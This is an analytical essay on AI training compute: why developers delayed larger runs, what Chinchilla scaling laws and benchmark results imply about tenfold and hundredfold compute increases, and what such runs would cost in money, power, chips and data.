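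In November 2024 Amodei described current models as costing about $1 billion, but two months later he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions, so he probably didn't have final runs in mind, at least for his own company's released models. The UK government avoided this ambiguity by forecasting development costs, which it put in the "hundreds of millions" of pounds or even billions. At least the lower end of that forecast has come true.

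### What held developers back?

The UK government listed four things that could stop the next models from being ten times larger: too little compute, flattening scaling laws, a shortage of data and slow adoption by customers. These are also possible explanations for the flat period before 2025 and GPT-5's step down.

**Compute was scarce.** Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At the speed Meta achieved, finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s. OpenAI would have had to take most of its chips away from its users and researchers for three months, which Josh You said "would be pretty irresponsible". A hundredfold jump over GPT-4 would have needed about twice as many chips.

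Even a tenfold jump required a new kind of site. Epoch AI notes that xAI, which moved remarkably fast, took four months to bring 100,000 H100s online. Running those chips for 90 days at the speed per chip that Meta achieved gives 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15 times GPT-4's training compute and roughly what Grok 3 used. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to persuade cloud companies to pay for the hardware, and those companies may have wanted good results from earlier models first. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of the hundredfold jump that people should "let the labs cook" because projects such as Stargate and Colossus 2 take time.

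**Scaling laws probably didn't flatten, but GPT-4.5 was a disappointment.** You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. That may well have influenced the decision to build GPT-5 on a smaller model. But OpenAI didn't yet have this result in 2023 and early 2024, so it can't explain the lack of larger models then. Models from different companies also differ in training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Epoch AI argues for comparing Grok 3 with Grok 2 instead, and finds a massive improvement. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, so it evidently still thought larger runs were worthwhile.

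**Developers still had enough text, but they were short of good reinforcement learning tasks.** Nesov's estimate for 2026 assumes a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters. Dividing 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by 6 × 1.3 trillion gives about 170 trillion training tokens, 11 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Nesov thinks developers have enough data for that and expects a shortage to start in 2027. But the UK government was referring to training data in general, and Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 does include a shortage of post-training tasks.

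**Customers used so much compute that they competed with training for chips.** One estimate that Transformer cites is that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to serving models. The UK government had worried about the opposite problem, that slow adoption would leave developers without money for the next run.

Serving also limited how large a model could usefully be. Chips have to read a model's parameters from memory as they generate text, and a standard server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The 1.8 trillion parameters reported in the GPT-4 leak would fill 1,800 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or about three servers, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Each new token has to pass through the servers in turn, which slows the answer. A Blackwell rack has about 14,000 gigabytes. On Nesov's assumptions, the largest model that can answer at a reasonable speed rises from 1.3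 trillion parameters on H100 servers to 27 trillion on Blackwell racks, if each parameter takes 4 bits.

*My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong page, dates the shift to larger systems to late 2025. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* predicted that OpenAI would probably have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of the new racks, in mid to late 2026. Astra came out in September 2026. Nesov's argument explains why a larger flagship had to wait, but it is weakened by the fact that a developer can train a large model and serve a distilled one.

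The UK government's list left out the possibility that developers would find better uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning. It also left out the possibility that they would wait, since better methods would let them do more with the same compute later. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a large run.

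xAI is a useful comparison here. It faced the same scaling laws as its rivals and had access to much the same public text, yet it went ahead with Grok 3 and Grok 4 while OpenAI moved to a smaller model. What it had was a very large cluster in one place and far fewer users to serve. It was also behind on algorithms, according to Epoch AI, so it had more reason to rely on scale. That points to chips, customers and cheaper alternatives as the main causes of the delay, with data and flattening scaling laws well behind.

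## What does ten or a hundred times more compute buy?

According to the best-known scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the prediction error that training can remove by about 30%, and a hundred times cuts it by about half. These figures measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can fix a program or solve an exam problem. Much of the improvement in 2025 and 2026 came from methods that the law doesn't cover.

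### The scaling law

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a large sample. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

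loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The other two terms are the loss added by using a limited number of parameters and training on a limited number of tokens. More compute can shrink only these two terms, which together are called the reducible error.

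The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead co-authors confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse.

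| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The higher β offsets much of the fivefold change in B. The practical difference is in how a developer should divide compute between parameters and training tokens. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla, because their other two methods led to that ratio.

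Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a bigger budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra. The best number of tokens per parameter changes in proportion to compute raised to the power (α − β) ÷ (α + β). When α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to zero, so the ratio hardly changes and the two should grow together. (With the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by only about a tenth.)

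Ten times the compute, split evenly, therefore means √10 or about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. With the corrected constants, the two penalties shrink to

3.16^−0.348 ≈ 0.67 and 3.16^−0.366 ≈ 0.66

of their former size, so the reducible error falls by about a third. The original constants give a fall of about 30%. For a hundredfold increase, parameters and tokens each grow tenfold, and the fall is 56% with the corrected constants or 50% with the original ones.

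The next table applies this to a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter with GPT-4's estimated compute. It assumes a standard design in which every token passes through all the parameters, so it doesn't describe GPT-4 itself.

| | GPT-4's compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.42 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Training tokens | 8.4 trillion | 26 trillion | 84 trillion |
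| Reducible error, original constants | 0.132 | 0.093 | 0.066 |
| Reducible error, corrected constants | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
| Total loss, corrected constants | 1.900 | 1.872 | 1.854 |

The total loss barely changes, because no amount of training can remove most of it. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 15.0% to 15.4% with ten times the compute, and to 15.7% with a hundred times. These figures don't indicate what the largest model can do that the smallest can't.

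The table also applies the formula far beyond the range of the models it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation. The formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' data well when fitted to all of it, but when fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones less well, and the errors grew with the gap in compute. The percentages are therefore better treated as rules of thumb than as forecasts.

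Developers also deliberately depart from the formula. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people may prefer a smaller one trained on more tokens, because it costs less to run. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

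### Lower loss, uneven results

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on over four times as many tokens. It predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 test collections, and it averaged 67.5% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

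The gains were uneven across subjects. Chinchilla scored 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics, but it did worse in four subjects and no better in two others. In college mathematics it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%, even though it was better at predicting mathematical text. Some of these tests have only about a hundred questions, so a five-point difference may be chance. Still, a forecaster who knew both models' losses exactly would have had little idea which subjects would improve.

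In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI measured how well compute alone predicts test scores. He used results from 11 families of language models and extrapolated each score across a tenfold increase in compute. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. The individual predictions were better than guessing, but an 18-point error could easily be the difference between a useless model and a useful one.

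### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, many researchers thought that some abilities were unpredictable in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples from published work and listed the compute at which each ability appeared.

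Arithmetic is the simplest case. Models in the GPT-3 family began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. They needed about 13 times as much, 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to begin adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers.

Such thresholds can mislead people, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used eight times the compute, did better than chance.

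*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that abilities seemed to emerge suddenly because of how they were scored. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

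They tested this explanation in several ways:

- On multiplication and addition problems, they rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth improvement.
- When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance.
- On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match and the other gives all or nothing on a multiple-choice question.

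Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six tasks, loss improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to choose between options.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports them on that point. It measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, instead of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Performance still stayed flat until pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and then rose. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, treats the definition of emergence as unsettled and discusses whether an ability that improves smoothly under a finer measure should count as emergent.

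Schaeffer and colleagues explain most of the examples, but their result is of limited help to forecasters. Someone who asks for a sum needs every digit to be right, so the strict score is the one that matters in practice. To predict that score, a forecaster would need to know more than the amount of compute. They would also need a smooth measure for that particular task, data from smaller models, and the relationship between the smooth measure and the strict score.

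### GPT-4.5 as a test

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of what larger pre-training achieves with ten times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as a step forward in scaling pre-training and post-training, and as a model that works without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The SimpleQA scores, for short factual questions, come from Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet*. The last column shows the share of GPT-4o's failures that GPT-4.5 eliminated.

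| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) | Failures eliminated by GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | – | 39% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | 38% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 30% |
| MMMLU (exams in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% | 19% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – | 17% |
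| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% | 12% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% | 11% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every test, most of all in factual knowledge and science. It quadrupled GPT-4o's score in mathematics but was still far behind o3-mini, a reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that many early users also found GPT-4.5 weaker than o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 at mathematics, coding and logic. However, o3-mini was slightly worse than GPT-4o on exams in many languages and much worse on freelance coding tasks.

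These gains don't isolate the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o already benefited from a year of better methods, and GPT-4.5 used only about seven times as much compute as GPT-4o by Epoch AI's central estimates. By Nesov's higher estimate for GPT-4o, the increase was less than twofold. A comparison with the original GPT-4 would show a larger improvement, but better methods would account for more of it.

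The price made these gains harder to sell. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*), which was 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The corresponding prices for o1 were $15 and $60. Developers could get the best answers in mathematics from a model that cost less than half as much per token.

### Algorithmic progress

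Another way to describe a tenfold increase in compute is by the years of algorithmic progress it saves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the usual rate for language models, about threefold a year, but the answer changes a lot with other estimates:

| Rate of algorithmic progress | Time to match ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Twofold a year (cited by the UK government in 2023) | 3.3 years |
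| Threefold a year (the usual estimate) | 2.1 years |
| Doubling every five months | 1.4 years |

The last rate is the high end of the range Epoch AI gave in early 2025, when it equated a tenfold increase in compute with about 17 months of progress.

The developer with the most compute usually benefits from better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets better performance from the same budget. If everyone can use the new methods, the largest developer keeps its lead and reaches new capabilities first. Smaller developers catch up only where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits.

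#### Does the threefold rate hold?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes the idea that better methods improve efficiency at a single rate. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over about a decade, or a little under threefold a year. The gains were far smaller in the newer study's experiments, which compared small models trained with and without the main innovations. At 10^16 FLOP, the gains may total only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that the study assumes over ten years.

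The study's explanation is that the most important innovations help large models much more than small ones. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind GPT. Most of the rest came from training models on more text relative to their size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

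If that is right, the threefold rate is an average over a decade with two large steps, so it is a poor guide to any particular year. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would also be due to scale, because the better methods would have achieved much less without more compute. But the study covers only pre-training, so it can't show how fast reinforcement learning has improved since 2024.

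*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test results to place models on one capability scale, even if they were evaluated on different tests. It then looks for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, or surpassed it with about the same amount. This method captures improvements that pre-training loss would miss. But the earlier models in the comparison covered too few levels of compute to check whether progress depends on scale, so the paper can't settle the dispute.

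### Effective compute and its critics

At the usual rates, training compute grows tenfold in 1.6 years. Methods improve threefold a year, or about 5.8-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, rises about 58-fold. A hundredfold increase in training compute takes 3.2 years and raises effective compute more than 3,000-fold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute is growing 4.5-fold a year and concludes that, once efficiency gains are included, the best models have improved as if compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Such totals are very uncertain, as the paper's wide ranges for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 show. It estimates that better pre-training methods gave a 5- to 50-fold gain and that effective compute grew by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6.

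The multiplication assumes that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. If a method is equivalent to 20 times more compute for a small model but thousands of times more for a large one, no single multiplier describes it.

The multiplier also depends on the task. o3-mini would have far more effective compute than GPT-4.5 if judged by competition mathematics, but less if judged by exams in many languages. Effective compute was a reasonable summary while developers mostly improved pre-training, which tends to help with many tasks. It is much less useful for comparing models whose strengths come from different kinds of training.

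### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest evidence of what reinforcement learning added. Its base model, GPT-4o, scored 53.6% on GPQA, and o1 had reached at least 70% by late 2024. GPT-4.5 later achieved about the same score through larger pre-training. Reinforcement learning was also extremely cheap at first, as R1-Zero's small budget for it showed.

Part of the gain depends on using more compute when the model runs. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to break a problem into steps, check its work and try another approach. All of that takes more tokens per answer, which moves some of the cost from the developer's training budget to the user's bill. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them, so a model's score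 depends on how much is spent.

Scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and divide up a task, can also improve performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on SWE-bench in late 2024, the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the same generation of models in a basic set-up. Historically, even the newest model in a basic set-up did not overtake the previous generation's best model and scaffold. The gap had narrowed by the institute's latest tests, perhaps because the benchmark was becoming too easy.

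These routes favour tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. GPT-4.5 gained most in knowledge of obscure facts, which depends more on the size of the model and its training text. A tenfold increase in pre-training compute would therefore bring different improvements from a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, even if both used the same number of FLOP.

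### The falling price of performance

The price of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen much faster than the price of hardware. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures the decline from 2023, and rougher evidence suggests a similar rate back to 2021.

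In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. This is faster than the average because prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. They fall about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up.

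The rate also varies by subject, from 7–10-fold a year for games to 16–19-fold for mathematics. An older analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline, based on 21,024 posted prices across 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, falling 0.73 log points. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those that may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimate.

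These results are compatible because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score, so their rate applies to buyers who always switch to that model. Zhu tracks prices across the market, where many buyers use newer models that reason for longer. Someone who needs only 2025's performance in 2026 can pay far less for it, but someone who always wants the best available answer may save nothing.

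Neither series measures the cost of training. Prices fall because of better chips, smaller models, better software and competition. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors are also subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses. But lower running costs do help make models more capable. When each attempt costs a thirteenth as much, a developer can run 13 times as many for the same money, both during reinforcement learning and when the model answers users.

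### What compute forecasts missed

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023, so its results cover a period when most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of cyber-security tasks that models could finish unaided rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute thinks better reasoning and better scaffolds probably reinforced each other.

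Under the scaling law, tripling compute cuts reducible error by about 18%. A forecaster in 2023 who knew the exact training compute of those later models, and allowed for threefold yearly algorithmic progress, would have expected a substantial improvement. But they would have had no reason to expect so much of it in long software tasks and competition mathematics.

Epoch AI came closer in early 2025 because it considered both larger training runs and more reinforcement learning. It expected the next models to use more than ten times GPT-4's compute, and perhaps a hundred times as much compute for reinforcement learning. It also predicted large gains in programming and mathematics. But it expected most of the overall improvement to come from larger training runs, whereas the GPT-5 that OpenAI then released very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

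GPT-6 Astra combined the two routes again in 2026, so its results can't show how much the extra scale contributed. Measuring that would require two models that differ only in the size of their pre-training, with the same reinforcement learning and the same compute for each answer. No developer has published such a comparison for frontier models.

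## Can the next tenfold and hundredfold increases be paid for and built?

A run with ten times Grok 4's compute would cost roughly $2–3 billion, and at least two existing sites probably have enough power for it. A hundredfold run using 8-bit arithmetic would cost $8–17 billion and would need hardware and buildings worth $130–275 billion. Developers could plausibly manage one around 2028 or 2029, but only if their revenue keeps growing at a rate that very few companies of their size have reached.

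### The cost of the next two steps

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is still the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary, so a tenfold increase would be 5 × 10^27 FLOP and a hundredfold increase 5 × 10^28. The estimates below assume a 100-day run at 40% utilisation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs or their successor, Rubin, which began shipping in 2026.

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, as an example of what one gigawatt can power, which is about 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. In 100 days at 16-bit precision, they would perform

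400,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

or twice that at 8-bit. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of owning and running it at $8.5 billion, or $2.3 billion for 100 days. This spreads the price of the servers and buildings over their useful lives and adds electricity, staff, taxes and the cost of capital, so it is a broader measure than the amortised cost of $40 million for GPT-4.

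For Rubin, Nesov's figures imply 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per gigawatt, at a cost about 20% higher.

| Step | Chips and number format | Power | GPUs | Amortised cost of the run | Acquisition cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times Grok 4 | Blackwell, 8-bit | 0.7 GW | 290,000 | $1.7 billion | $27 billion |
| 10 times | Blackwell, 16-bit | 1.4 GW | 580,000 | $3.4 billion | $55 billion |
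| 100 times | Rubin, 8-bit | 2.9 GW | 830,000 | $8 billion | $130 billion |
| 100 times | Blackwell, 8-bit | 7.2 GW | 2.9 million | $17 billion | $275 billion |
| 100 times | Blackwell, 16-bit | 14.5 GW | 5.8 million | $34 billion | $550 billion |

The cost of the hundredfold step depends heavily on the number format. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, while earlier chips were only twice as fast at 8-bit. A developer that trained in 16-bit would gain little from Rubin and would still need more than $500 billion of hardware and buildings.

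The cost of the run also depends on how long the servers stay useful. Epoch AI's annual figure rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. The 16-bit tenfold run would cost $5.2 billion in the first case and $2.8 billion in the second. The construction cost per gigawatt is less uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's newer Memphis site, will cost $58 billion when it reaches 1,531 megawatts, which is also $38 billion per gigawatt. The Information cites an estimate by Jensen Huang of as much as $50 billion per gigawatt.

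All these figures are too low if a 2026 model has already overtaken Grok 4. If we start from Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the tenfold and hundredfold runs are each 2.6 times larger. The tenfold run would cost $4–9 billion. The hundredfold run on Rubin would cost about $21 billion and require a $340 billion site.

### Power

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the site's total annual cost. The difficulty is finding a place that can supply that much power.

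Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the power available to their computing hardware. In November 2026, New Carlisle led with 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had led in September. Epoch AI expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order could easily be wrong.

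Colossus 2 and Abilene each have enough power for the 8-bit tenfold run, provided their chips are mostly Blackwells. The 16-bit version needs more power than any single site has today, but less than these five should have when finished:

| Site | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
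| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

None of them could supply the 2.9 gigawatts needed to finish a hundredfold run in 100 days. Developers could instead train across several sites, as Epoch AI says Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, or accept a longer run. Lee expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, at 16-bit precision. That is about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, enough for the tenfold run in about a month and the hundredfold run in about 11 months. Epoch AI now expects the site to be finished in the second quarter of 2028, so Lee's date may be somewhat early.

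Developers' total power supply is also growing quickly. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that means 12 gigawatts, a hundredfold run on Rubin would use about a quarter of it. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, but Nesov thinks those figures include capacity that cloud companies use to sell the two developers' models. He estimates that each will have 3–4 gigawatts for its own use.

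### Chips

At 16-bit precision, the tenfold run needs about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with TPUs equal to 2 million H100s.

The hundredfold run would need the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, roughly as many as were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The industry had sold the equivalent of 20 million by then, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12–16 million were running. The chips sold each quarter add 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, so 15 million should be a modest share of the world's stock by 2028.

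Manufacturers can't expand every part of the supply chain at the same speed. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected silicon wafers to become the constraint after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of the most relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer, in 2023, so production could grow for several years by taking capacity from other products. Once that is no longer possible, Dean expects growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold, before counting improvements in each chip.

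Leading developers have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI had 10–15% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half between them. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the world's stock. Training compute will probably have increased a hundredfold before that point, but a second hundredfold increase would come after it.

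### Training data

Nesov assumes developers can find 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data, perhaps half of it text. On his assumptions, the tenfold run would ideally use about 320 trillion tokens and the hundredfold run about 1,400 trillion.

Developers can cover such a gap by training on the same data more than once, making the model larger than would otherwise be best, or both. Nesov splits the gap evenly between the two methods. For the hundredfold run, the gap is sevenfold, so the model would go through the data about 2.7 times and have 2.7 times as many active parameters as it would with unlimited data. He thinks up to four or five passes are tolerable.

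On this account, a data shortage makes large runs less efficient but doesn't prevent them. Nesov expects a 2028 model to have 15 times the compute of the 2026 one and a sparser design, in which each token uses a smaller share of the parameters. The sparser design should double the benefit of the extra compute, to 30-fold, but he guesses that scarce data will reduce it to about 20-fold.

The 200 trillion figure is an assumption, and developers don't disclose how much data they have. A commenter on Nesov's post thinks they could have far more, including images, video and code collected from users. The commenter also cites research suggesting that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with scale, in which case the shortage would arrive sooner. Nesov's calculation covers only pre-training.

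### The length of the run

A developer without enough chips can train for longer. Spread over a full year, the hundredfold run on Rubin would need 0.8 gigawatts instead of 2.9, and the site would cost about $36 billion instead of $130 billion. The amortised cost would stay at about $8 billion, because the run would use the same number of chip-hours.

But the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Over the same year, better methods would cut the compute needed for the same performance by about two-thirds, and newer chips would offer more computation per dollar. A competitor that started six months later could finish at about the same time with a better model. Epoch AI therefore treats one year as a practical limit. If runs keep getting longer at the current rate, they will reach that limit around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036.

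Epoch AI thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer. To keep up the earlier pace, developers would have to add chips faster, even as it became harder to increase their share of the world's supply.

### Who would pay?

Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own most of the hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that these companies spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' expected spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, though some of that pays for future capacity and upkeep of existing systems. The site for a tenfold run would cost 4–8% of that sum, and the site for a hundredfold run on Rubin about 19%.

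However, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that these companies' capital spending would overtake the cash their operations generate in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building.

#### Borrowing

Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that funds Anthropic's programme of data centres and chips. The company announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

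The larger part is $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of this protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. The protected lenders are also repaid first, which explains part of the difference. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data-centre projects, with similar support from Google.

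Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the tenfold step, since this one financing programme is about as large as the cost of the site that step would need. The programme is less reassuring about the hundredfold step, because most of its lenders relied on guarantees from suppliers, who would lose sales in the same slump that triggered the guarantees. Investors bought only $4.5 billion of the TPU debt without such a guarantee.

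The Information instead describes capital as the main bottleneck, based on a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would take nearly $7 trillion of investment. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller cloud companies that depend heavily on outside money. Both views could be correct, since lenders may finance Anthropic's chips but charge a smaller company much more to borrow.

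#### Revenue and the case for a slowdown

Developers eventually have to earn back what they spend on training. SiliconANGLE (2026) argues that training is a permanent cost of the business. OpenAI and Anthropic report their profitability both with and without training costs, and SiliconANGLE considers the figures without them misleading, because a developer that stopped training would soon have nothing competitive to sell. If revenue doesn't cover the next model as well as the current one, spending has to slow when investors stop making up the difference. Axios reported in April, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was already reducing demand for its shares.

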